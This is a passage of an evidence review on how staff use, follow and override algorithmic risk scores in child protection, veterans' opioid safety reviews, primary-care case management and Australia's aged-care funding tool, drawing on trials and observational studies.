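The idea that the score helps people think through a confusing file has better support from the kinds of case where it helped. Almost all the reduction in harm occurred in difficult cases, those where the notes recorded uncertainty, the discussion took at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. Difficult cases also involved more harm to begin with, so there was more to prevent, but the score made essentially no difference where the notes recorded no uncertainty, which fits this explanation.

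A care manager might benefit in the same way. If a score has already summarised three years of admissions and prescriptions, she can spend the call asking what has changed since the last one. The Colorado trial makes this worth testing, but in that trial a team spent about 20 minutes on each case and had to reach a unanimous decision. A nurse working through a call list alone usually has much less time and has no colleagues to question her reading of the score.

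### Would the score have done better without the staff?

If the score predicts harm, perhaps the teams should have followed it. The researchers could not test this directly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score and rules it out for others, so they ran simulations instead.

In the main simulation they ranked the control group by score and supposed that the county investigated the top 30%. Where this rule agreed with what the workers had done, they used the child's actual outcome. Where the workers had investigated and the rule would not, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which is generous to the rule. Where the rule would have investigated and the workers had not, they replaced the child's harm y with

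max(y − R, H),

where R is an assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible value of the index. They then tried many values of R. For values below one standard deviation, which they consider realistic, staff with the score did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The simulation therefore gives no reason to hand the decision to the score. It falls short of proving that staff add something, although the assumptions do lean the other way.

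Another simulation tested whether the county should have made investigation compulsory for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean when the teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above it when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). A compulsory rule would have caught some badly harmed children before the tool was introduced, but teams with the tool were already catching most of them, so the rule would mostly have added visits.

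The score-only rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, without a clear gain in their safety.

The results for Black children are more striking but much less certain. In the control group, low-scoring Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-scoring children, and access to the score removed nearly all of that gap. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, 3.6% of the sample, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them into high and low, found no significant change. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

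### A duty to review, with the score already on the screen

The US veterans' health service ran a trial that was almost the reverse of Colorado's. Staff could already see the scores, and the trial varied whether they had to act on them.

The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. STORM's dashboard covers every patient with such a prescription and lists their risk factors and the safety measures already in place (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019, *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*). In March 2018 the VA ordered its medical centres to review all patients in the "very high" category, then the top 1% of scores. A multidisciplinary team had to consider whether each patient needed something more, such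 as a referral to a pain specialist or a supply of naloxone, which reverses overdoses. The VA's suicide-risk procedure also mandates a review.

The service later extended the category to the top 5% in two waves, choosing at random which centres went first, and did not tell the centres about the change. A patient just outside the top 1% could therefore keep the same estimated risk but receive a different label and a compulsory review. The trial compared 44,042 such patients at 140 centres.

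The duty changed who got attention. Staff reviewed 4.2% of patients before it applied to them and 29.8% afterwards, and patients under the duty received on average half a safety measure more. Still, about 70% of patients under the duty had no recorded review during about four months of follow-up. The wider category strained clinicians' time, and many centres had to look for quicker ways to do the reviews.

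The effect on health is less clear. In both groups, 12.2% of patients had a recorded serious adverse event, such as an overdose, a fall or a suicide attempt. Yet the adjusted odds of death were 22% lower under the duty (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). One possible explanation is that reviews brought patients into closer contact with staff, who then recorded events they would otherwise have missed. Deaths are recorded even without such contact.

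But mortality was an exploratory outcome that the researchers added after the trial began. The unadjusted death rates were 6.7% without the duty and 6.9% with it, so the benefit appears only after adjusting for time, medical centre and patients' characteristics. A trial with a staggered rollout must adjust for time, but the result here depends heavily on the statistical model.

A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. At a death rate of 6.7%, an odds ratio of 0.78 implies about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but only about 26 more patients per 100 had a review. If the reviews alone prevented the deaths, they would have had to lower the death rate among those 26 by more than five percentage points, preventing most of their deaths. That is hard to believe unless staff chose the patients in greatest danger or the "very high" label helped patients who never had a formal review.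 At the weak end of the confidence interval, the reviews would have had to lower the rate by about 1.5 points, which is more plausible.

### When a review may do harm

Among veterans with newly diagnosed opioid use disorder, the same extension of the duty was associated with more deaths. Rastegar, in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, comments on a secondary analysis of 28,251 of these patients, including 8,930 in the case review group. Of all the patients, 1.4% died within 90 days of diagnosis. The odds of death were 1.74 times as high in the review group (confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). The analysis grouped patients by the status of the centre that diagnosed them, so a team may not have reviewed every case in the review group.

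Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds of death were 5.87 times as high as in the control group. Rastegar suggests that clinicians may have stopped or reduced the drugs too quickly, and that centres may have had too little treatment to offer. This is plausible, because a team reviewing a dangerous prescription can easily conclude that it should end. But the comparison selects patients by what happened after their diagnosis, and clinicians may have stopped the drugs for the patients who were already doing worst. The interval, from 1.85 to 18.58, is also very wide.

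The two mortality findings are compatible because they concern different patients. A review could protect someone on a stable prescription but endanger someone whose clinician responds by withdrawing it. Neither finding is firm enough to settle whether mandated review saves lives. A care management service that requires staff to review high-scoring patients also needs some guidance on which responses are safe and a supply of the help that reviewers are likely to recommend.

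### Does the threat of oversight produce more reviews?

The veterans' service also tested whether a threat would make centres comply. It ordered all of them to do the reviews, but warned only a random half of consequences for falling short. According to Chinman and colleagues, a centre in that half would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and extra oversight if it had completed fewer than 97% of its reviews after six months.

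The warning did not increase the share of patients reviewed. Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, surveyed the staff responsible for the reviews and had completion rates for 89 centres. In the summer of 2018, when the duty still covered only the top 1%, the median centre had reviewed 71% of its patients, and the rate did not differ between centres with and without the warning. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, followed patients for longer, up to November 2019. They found no difference in serious adverse events or deaths, and patients at the centres without the warning were significantly more likely to get a review.

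It isn't clear why the warning would have reduced reviews, and the result doesn't show that oversight is counterproductive in general, because a threat of future supervision is different from a supervisor who looks at the cases every week. The survey by Rogal and colleagues suggests that local routines matter more. Completion rates were 40% higher at centres that monitored and adjusted their review process, and 32% higher at centres that regularly shared lessons. Well-run centres probably do these things anyway, so the survey cannot show that the routines caused the extra reviews.

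### Lists for Welsh general practices

The PRISMATIC trial in south Wales is closer to ordinary care management, and its results were discouraging. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues invited 77 general practices and recruited the 32 that volunteered (*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, 2018). Groups of practices received the PRISM risk tool in random order over a year. The researchers compared 230,099 patients' use of health services before and after each practice's start date.

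PRISM estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year and divides each practice's patients into four levels. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, sets out the care each level was expected to need. People at the highest level, 0.5% of patients, were to have individual case management. Those at the next level were to have disease management, those below them support to look after themselves, and everyone else prevention. Practices received two hours of training and could decide how to use the scores.

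Practices also had a financial reason to use the scores. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* describes a Welsh scheme that paid practices to list the 5% of their patients at increased risk, review a tenth of that list, prepare plans for the people they reviewed and hold at least four meetings a year about them. Practices in the trial received these payments throughout but did not have to do the work until they had the software, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the required work.

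Staff rarely used the tool. They logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice, and most practices printed a list, mainly for the payment scheme. Printing a list is enough to meet a requirement for quarterly meetings, but the list soon goes out of date when the scores change every month.

After PRISM was introduced, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. Health care costs rose by £76 per patient per year (confidence interval £46 to £106), although the tool itself cost only 11 pence per patient in its first year. Death rates did not change. In surveys, patients reported better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction with their care.

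Snooks and colleagues suggest that the lists and payments alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams but never did, so a doctor who found a frail patient with several untreated problems had few new ways to help that patient at home.

This explanation is reasonable for the patients on the lists, but it cannot easily account for the whole increase. Multiplying the extra cost per patient at each risk level by the number of patients suggests that about three-fifths of the increase came from the 80% of people at lowest risk, whom practices had no duty to review. Another change over the same period may have contributed, despite the adjustment for trends.

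The result for the top 0.5% also depends on the scale. Their admissions rose on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of patients with very many admissions, but fell slightly, by 0.063 per person per year, in the original units. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the lists failed to reduce admissions than that they increased admissions among the frailest patients.

### A score with outreach staff attached

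UCLA Health, a health system in Los Angeles, linked its risk scores to specific staff and tasks. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) describes a model that identified primary care patients with more than a 35% chance of an emergency visit or hospital admission within a year. A nurse or social worker managed the care of the top 5% of this group. Coordinators supported others who had recently been in hospital or made repeated emergency visits, and clinic staff contacted the rest about missed appointments and outstanding tests. Staff aimed to reach everyone on their lists at least once a quarter.

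The system introduced the programme in stages across groups of clinics. In the main analysis of 3,007 patients from the two higher tiers, potentially preventable admissions fell by 27% relative to clinics that had not yet started, with a confidence interval from 6% to 44%. The study defined "potentially preventable" broadly, to cover admissions other than those for injuries and childbirth. Admissions of all kinds fell by 19% and emergency visits by 15%, but neither fall was quite statistically significant. The study had only four groups of clinics, and the pandemic began just after the third had started, so the true effect could be much smaller.

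Suppose, though, that the 27% is right. Let Y(s, o) be the average number of admissions, where s is 1 if a score chooses the patients and 0 if it does not, and o is 1 if outreach staff contact them and 0 if patients get usual care. The study estimated the total change, which has two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of using the score to choose who gets outreach. The second is the effect of outreach to patients chosen another way, such as by their doctors. If doctors would have named mostly the same people, nearly all the benefit is in the second bracket, and the health system could have gotten it without a model. The study had no clinics with outreach staff but no score, so it cannot separate the two effects.

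### Separating the score from what comes with it

The trials differ in what they changed, and this limits what each can say about the score.

| Trial | Did access to a score differ? | What else differed? | What the result can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | Yes | Nothing by design | The effect of seeing the score |
| Veterans, wider review | No | A duty to review and a "very high" label | The effect of the duty and label together |
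| Veterans, warning (Minegishi and colleagues) | No | A threat of extra oversight | The effect of the threat |
| Wales (Snooks and colleagues) | Yes | Training and a paid duty to review | The whole package, without new community services |
| Los Angeles (*Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions*) | Yes | Organised outreach by named staff | The whole package, including outreach |

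Only the Colorado result can be credited to the score. There, the score improved staff's choice of which children to investigate and probably made children safer, while the number of investigations stayed the same. A score alone is unlikely to make staff review many more high-risk people. In the veterans' service, staff could already see the scores, but the number of reviews rose sharply when review became compulsory, and was then limited by clinicians' time.

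The evidence on outcomes in care management is weaker. The contrast between Wales and Los Angeles suggests that a list of patients is useful only when staff and services are available to follow it up. But the two places also differ in other ways, including their health systems and the patients they selected, so the gap between a 1% rise and a 27% fall cannot all be attributed to outreach.

A service could test this for less money than these trials cost. The fictional county programme for older people could keep its four care managers and 240 places, and randomly split the local family doctors' practices into two groups. Care managers would use the score to help fill the places in one group, and rely on referrals and their own knowledge in the other. Any difference in admissions would come from the score, because the amount of outreach would be the same. To measure the effect of the outreach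 itself, the county would also have to vary the number of places. If more people qualified than it could serve, it could do this fairly by drawing lots among those the care managers considered equally suitable.

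## Overriding a score

An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the score or from the action the score calls for. Grimon and Mills found that when social workers in the Colorado trial could see a score, they chose different children for reasons the score did not capture. But those workers had nothing to override, because the score did not call for any particular action. Some services let staff change the score itself, and researchers can then compare both the old and new scores with what happened to the patient.

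### Why staff change a score

A nurse departs from the score for three patients, each for a different reason. The score puts Rosa at medium risk, but the nurse knows that Rosa has stopped taking her heart tablets, so she corrects the estimate by raising the score. Karl has a high score, and the nurse agrees that he is likely to go into hospital. She rejects the action that would follow from the score and takes him off the list, because he is receiving hospice care and does not want more phone calls. Dev has a medium score, which the nurse thinks is about right. She raises it anyway to obtain resources for him, because he is about to lose his flat and only high-risk patients can see the social worker.

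Only Rosa's override should make the score a better predictor. If the nurse lowers Karl's score to take him off the list and he then goes into hospital, the change will look like a mistake. The change to Dev's score will also look like a mistake if he stays out of hospital, even if the social worker kept him out. If staff can express all three judgments only by changing the score, the service will have trouble learning which were good.

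*Risk Stratification in Primary Care* (2022) reports interviews with nine clinicians at a university health system in Oregon who had adjusted their patients' risk scores. They said they occasionally raised a score to get a patient more help, regardless of how they judged the patient's risk.

The Massachusetts programme separated two of these judgments by asking practices whether each listed patient was high-risk and then whether the patient would benefit from care management. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* found that doctors answered the two questions on different grounds. They were more likely to call patients high-risk if they had recent hospital stays, long spells in a nursing facility or new diagnoses. Clinical need had far less influence on which high-risk patients they referred. They were more likely to refer older people and people from poorer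 areas, and less likely to refer patients who had already used hospice services, even though they agreed that those patients were high-risk.

### A US rule that required an adjustment

Comprehensive Primary Care Plus (CPC+) was a payment programme run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency in charge of Medicare. CMS paid participating practices a care management fee so that they could hire and train staff. It divided the practices into two tracks, with more demanding requirements in Track 2.

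CMS's *CPC+ Care Delivery Requirements Crosswalk* (2019) sets out the 2018 rule. A practice first had to sort all its patients by risk with an algorithm that used diagnoses, insurance claims or other electronic data. The care team then had to add its own perception of risk and adjust the result where needed. The rule covered every Track 2 practice and Track 1 practices in their second year. Practices had to offer continuing care management to patients who were at increased risk and likely to benefit from it.

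The adjustment was therefore meant to correct the risk estimate. Whether the patient was likely to benefit was a separate test, so a doctor who raised a score only to obtain resources was using the rule for something it was not meant for, although the practice might have properly reached the same patient another way.

CMS loosened the rule for 2019, asking only that practices risk-stratify all their patients, without saying how. A later programme, Primary Care First, also required risk-stratified care management, but CMS (2021) described the programme's requirements as less prescriptive than those of CPC+.

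### Opposite results in Oregon and Pennsylvania

Two health systems that followed the rule studied whether the second step improved predictions. They used different scores from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. One study, *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity in a Comprehensive Primary Care Plus*, by Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues, covers clinics at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia.

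| | Oregon | Penn |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47,940 adults, 23% of them 65 or over | 94,546 people on Medicare, median age 71 |
| Period of the scores | July to December 2018 | September 2017 to December 2020 |
| Scale | 0 to 4 | 0 to 15 |
| Largest change allowed | One point | No limit reported |
| Outcomes | Emergency visit, hospital admission and death in 2019, each taken separately | Emergency visit or hospital admission within six months, taken together |
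| Measure | AUC | R² |
| Prediction after adjustment | Slightly better | Worse |

Clinicians in Oregon left 85.7% of scores unchanged, lowered 7.5% and raised 6.8%. Their changes raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.689 for emergency visits, from 0.649 to 0.663 for hospital admissions and from 0.721 to 0.753 for deaths. The adjusted scores correctly ranked about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who was admitted to hospital and one who was not. The equivalent gain for deaths was 32 pairs in 1,000, even though clinicians changed only about one score in seven.

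Of the patients whose scores clinicians raised, 32% had at least one of the three outcomes in the following year, compared with 26% of those whose scores clinicians lowered. The 26% rate was above the average for all patients, but the reductions may still have been right, because a patient moved down from the top category can still be at fairly high risk.

At Penn, clinicians' changes to the score made prediction worse for both Black and white patients, as measured by R², which is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that a score accounts for. Every version of the score worked less well for Black patients. Weissman and colleagues report that adjustment slightly narrowed this gap, but it did so only because white patients' scores lost more accuracy than Black patients' scores did, so the narrowing should not count as progress.

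### What could explain the difference?

The two populations differ in age and race, but neither difference seems to explain the different results. Among Oregon patients aged 65 and over, adjustment still improved the AUC for all three outcomes. Penn's higher share of Black patients (22%, against 3% in Oregon) cannot explain the decline there, because it also occurred among white patients.

Oregon's one-point limit is a better candidate because it caps the damage from a bad override. However, one point can be a big change on a five-point scale. Category 3 covered risks from 20% to 59%, so a clinician could still move someone with a 20% risk into category 4, which began at 60%.

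Penn's clinicians also seem to have lowered many of the higher scores. The upper quartile fell from 3 to 2 after adjustment, while the median stayed the same. In Oregon, by contrast, increases and reductions were about equally common. Lowering scores without good information makes them less useful. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 2 and a 10% risk, and another 100 have a score of 3 and a 20% risk. If a clinician moves a random half of the second group down to 2, the average risk among patients with a score of 2 rises to 13%, and the AUC falls from about 0.60 to 0.55. Penn's clinicians were surely not acting at random, but if they lowered scores because patients were already getting good care, or because they did not think care management would help, the effect on prediction could be similar.

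The choice of measure probably matters less than it seems, because both the AUC and Penn's R² mostly reflect how well a score ranks patients. Like the AUC, Penn's R² did not penalise a score that was too high or too low for everyone, because the researchers estimated a separate risk for each score level before calculating it. But Oregon's gain for emergency visits was so small that another measure might have reversed it.

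The choice of outcome may matter more. Oregon's largest gain was for deaths, which Penn did not count. *Primary Care Visit Cadence Based on Risk* (Bhatt, Majerczyk and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' unaided judgment with machine learning at Oak Street Health, a US chain of clinics for people on Medicare. The models were better than the clinicians at predicting high costs and hospital admissions, but not deaths. Doctors may be better at recognising that someone is dying than at predicting who will go to an emergency department.

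A good override could also look wrong if a doctor raised a patient's score and the resulting care prevented an admission, because the patient would then count as a false positive. Weissman and colleagues could not account for this. But patients in Oregon could also get care management because of their adjusted scores, and patients whom the algorithm itself ranked highly could get it in both places. Prevented admissions therefore explain the studies' opposite results only if Penn's programmes were much more effective than Oregon's or gave much more of their help to patients whose scores doctors had raised, and neither study measured that.

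Finally, Oregon's algorithm left out much that clinicians could use to improve its scores. Its inputs were insurance, relationship status, having a primary care clinician, past hospital and emergency visits, and 12 diagnoses. The odds that a clinician would raise a score were nearly five times as high for patients on more than ten medicines, and nearly twice as high for patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Penn's algorithm was proprietary, so it is unclear whether it already included such facts. The most likely explanation is some mix of a simpler algorithm, the counting of deaths and a tight limit on changes in Oregon, but the two studies are not enough to confirm it. If clinicians had recorded why they changed each score, the explanation could have been much clearer.

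### Doctors' judgment in smaller practices

Both of those health systems are large. In *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization*, Dorr, Ross and colleagues (2021) studied six primary care practices in Oregon that had sorted 40,342 patients by risk. Four practices adjusted an algorithm's score, one used an algorithm alone and one relied on clinicians' intuition. The researchers compared each practice's high-risk group with a group of the same size chosen by the Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCC) score, the standard Medicare measure.

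Of the 6,771 patients whom either method put in the top group, only 2,613 were in both. The researchers had reliable outcome data for 3,381 patients, nearly all of them on Medicare. In the four practices that adjusted a score, the high-risk group included 36% of the patients who were hospitalized in the next year, and the HCC group included 44%. In the practice that used intuition, the figures were 13% and 30%.

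Dorr and colleagues' conclusion that adjustment improved prediction is too strong. They compared practices that had different patients and used different algorithms, rather than comparing patients' scores before and after adjustment. Only one practice used intuition alone, and only one used an algorithm alone. On hospital admissions, the algorithm-only practice fell six percentage points short of the HCC score, while the practices that adjusted fell nine points short. The study does give a good reason not to rely on intuition alone, though that result comes from one practice with 359 patients.

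The practices had to give care management to most of the people they rated highest. Any admissions this prevented probably reduced the apparent accuracy of their ratings more than that of the HCC score, which they did not act on.

The practices' confidence in their own methods did not reflect how accurate those methods were. The methods that practices rated lower came closer to the HCC score, or slightly beat it, in predicting high costs and repeated emergency visits. The researchers found this puzzling and suggested that staff who want to keep improving a score may be harder to satisfy.

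Oak Street Health uses risk tiers to determine how often patients have regular appointments. After the comparison with clinicians' judgment, it adopted the machine learning tiers but let care teams move a patient up or down, which is a reasonable division of labour. Bhatt and colleagues report that clinicians typically agreed with the assigned tier. Their comparison supports starting from the model, but it does not show whether the overrides helped.

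### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In all these studies, staff were adjusting a score that worked as designed. There is also evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child protection tool displayed wrong scores.

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. The tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the worker saw the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor approved, so this was a default with second sign-off, in the terms used earlier.

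The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so a family's past contact with child protection could be left out of the calculation. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct, but some were far off.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed incorrect scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen. They excluded reports that the county was legally required to investigate and reports about families already under investigation.

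Staff investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled reports was more than nine points. Workers overrode mistaken labels more often than correct ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated reports that staff had sent them, compared with 15% of the others. This is a useful check because the investigators did not see the score. It cannot cover families whom nobody visited, and any statistical audit of overrides has the same problem.

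A worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score and the worker's decision would both reflect the family's real history. But staff do not seem to have ignored the score. Among reports whose recalculated score would have resulted in the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed around 45%. This is a before-and-after comparison, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change in policy or in the types of calls that would explain the increase.

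The result for wrong labels is only partly reassuring, because staff still investigated more than half of these reports. Some of those families may well have needed a visit. In other cases, the label or the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged an override. The study cannot separate these explanations because every report with the label also needed a supervisor's approval to override.

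### Why the records mattered

Workers could correct the scores because they had the records that the faulty software was misreading. If a query returned zero past reports for a family that had six, a worker could open the county's data system and see all six. They had also heard the new allegation, which the tool did not use, and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

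The tool did not show workers its inputs, and it isn't clear whether showing them would have helped. Workers might have noticed a row of suspicious zeros and found the fault sooner, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

In this study a "wrong" score is one that differs from the recalculated score. It was not necessarily wrong about the child, because the recalculated score was also a prediction, with its own false positives and false negatives. Some of the differences were not due to the fault. Information about a family changes as a case develops, and the recalculation might use a different alleged perpetrator from the one named when the call came in.

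The study is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can make up for missing data, but much weaker evidence that they can spot a false positive from a model that is working properly. The clinicians in Oregon and at Penn were trying to do the latter. Data failures are common enough in health care for the result to matter. A care manager who can open patients' charts may notice that a score doesn't account for a hospital stay, but one who receives only names and scores probably won't.

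### The Allegheny tool by 2026

The county has kept the tool but changed it several times. It introduced a new model in November 2018 and updated it in 2019. Later versions predict only removal from home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the county stopped predicting whether there would be another report because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

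In the clearest cases, staff now see a label instead of the score. By April 2024, the software labeled a report "high-risk protocol" and defaulted to investigating if the score was 18 to 20 and at least one child was under 16. It labeled a report "low-risk protocol" and defaulted to not investigating if the score was 12 or below and every child was at least seven. According to the county, supervisors regularly overrode both defaults. In the tool's early period, they had overridden about a quarter of the mandatory labels.

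The default for a low-risk report is easier to override than the default for a high-risk one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a worker needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report but not to send a low-risk one for investigation. This difference may be sensible if missing an abused child is the worse mistake, but it adds to the number of families who face an unnecessary visit.

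The same study, the most recent large evaluation of the tool, covers reports of neglect and similar concerns up to September 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among high-scoring reports, most of which came under the default, the gap fell by 6 points. The overall gap later widened again, while the reduction for high-scoring reports appears to have lasted. This is consistent with the default having caused most of the reduction.

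The evidence is limited because the study compares the years before and after the tool arrived, and two of its three authors helped develop the tool. The study did find that the share of reports that staff closed and that led to a removal within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises earlier work by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that the tool's own recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. This finding and that of Rittenhouse and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff before they had it. Together the studies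 suggest that staff using the tool produced smaller racial gaps than either the staff or the score would have produced alone, although the county never planned to use the score without staff.

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), still presents the tool as a support for professional judgment. It describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is misleading because the model predicts court-ordered removal. A worker who takes the description literally may not realise what needs correcting. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter investigation highly critical of such tools, reported in July 2026 that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the Allegheny tool had been open since 2022 without public findings.

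### Is the right to override worth having?

The usual case for letting staff override a score has three premises:

1. Staff know relevant things that the score leaves out.
2. When they override the score, they use that knowledge well.
3. The gain exceeds the cost of less consistent decisions.

The first premise has the most support. The Oregon clinicians said they considered how well patients managed their illnesses and how much support they had at home, and electronic records contain little about either. Doctors in Massachusetts used facts about hospice care and poverty to decide whom to refer. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of child protection caseworkers' discussions. When their decisions differed from the score, caseworkers also said that it lacked context, and that it gave too much weight to a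 family's history and to particular risk factors.

But some of what staff know is already recorded, such as the number of medicines and the blood sugar results that seem to have influenced Oregon's doctors, and a better model could include it. As models improve, the knowledge that only staff have may shrink to recent events, home life and what the patient wants. Knowing a patient longer doesn't necessarily reveal more risk either. In Massachusetts, doctors were more likely to call patients high-risk if they had known them for a shorter time. They may have arranged good support for the patients they had known longer, or they may be more cautious about people they don't know well.

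The second premise is much less secure. For prediction, the evidence from Oregon supports it and the evidence from Penn contradicts it. The Allegheny evidence supports it for missing data, but staff there had the records and a supervisor checked some of their overrides. Dorr and colleagues add little either way. The transcripts in Wildeman also give reason for caution. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and rarely changed their decisions to match a score. Their objections may have been correct, but people can also produce reasonable objections to defend decisions they have already made.

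This evidence is also mainly about correcting estimates. None of these studies tested whether patients like Karl were better off without a call, or whether patients like Dev benefited from the help they got after their scores were raised. A study of prediction cannot answer either question, because it counts an override as a success only if the patient's outcome matches the new score. Rejecting an unsuitable action may well be the most valuable use of an override, but this view rests mostly on common sense.

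No study here weighs the benefits of overrides against their drawbacks, as the third premise requires, and the drawbacks can be large. The Massachusetts practices differed greatly in how many of their listed patients they classed as high-risk, and the study has no outcome data to show that the differences helped anyone. Overrides also take staff time. Oregon's clinicians reviewed 47,940 scores and changed about 6,900, or one in seven. Even at one minute per patient, that review would take about 800 hours of clinicians' time for a modest improvement in ranking.

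A service can get much of the benefit with less effort by having staff review only the patients near the threshold, where a small change affects who gets help, and those about whom they have new information. Allegheny's experience suggests that a default can also make decisions more consistent while still allowing overrides. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 workers who had handled reports before and after the tool was introduced, and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less from worker to worker afterwards. However, a default will also prevent some good overrides.

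The evidence justifies a right to override a score in individual cases, provided that staff can open the records behind it, but not asking clinicians to review every patient's score, as CPC+ did. It also matters whether the right lets staff depart from a score without changing it. If it does, a care manager in the fictional county service for older people could opt Karl out of the call without changing his score, and propose Dev for one of the four referral places without inflating his. She would then need to change a score only for someone like Rosa, and the service could later check whether those changes were right.

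## Scores that staff may not override

Since November 2025, an algorithm in Australia has set an older person's level of home care funding from an aged care assessor's answers about that person. Assessors may not choose another level even if they are sure the algorithm's is wrong, so they have far less freedom over funding than the care manager in the fictional county service has over her call list.

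The Australian system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, uses fixed rules to classify people's present needs. It does not forecast hospital admissions or any other event, so its record provides little evidence about how accurate predictive models are. But its result is binding, and the dispute over it shows how a binding score affects the authority of the staff who work with it.

### From the interview to the funding

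Support at Home, a national programme, pays towards services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. An assessor interviews the older person about their physical, cognitive and social needs and enters the answers in the tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can carry out home support assessments and clinical assessors comprehensive ones. The tool also contains 11 established tests and questionnaires, which assessors use when relevant.

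The algorithm then works in three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law. The first layer identifies what the person can do. The second accounts for how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. The programme's legal rules set out the first two layers, but not the regression equations used in the third.

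Ongoing support has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the cost of a one-level error in either direction at A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The algorithm can also place someone in a separate home support programme or classify them as ineligible for ongoing help. Another algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

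Finally, an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve services, makes the formal decision. The delegate must follow the programme's rules, which the department says forbid any ongoing level other than the algorithm's. Unlike the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, the delegate must approve that level however much she knows. Her authority over the level is therefore only formal, and the real authority belongs to the people who wrote the rules and the equations.

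An assessor may believe that a woman whose answers produce level 3 needs level 5. The assessor can check the answers and correct any mistakes, but if the answers are accurate, the assessor has to accept level 3 for ongoing home support. The assessor can still write the support plan, and may override the result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care.

### How assessors lost the override

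Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to use clinical judgment to override the result. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors could no longer do this when Support at Home began in November, and that the change was made without public consultation. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the new system a betrayal of what the group had intended.

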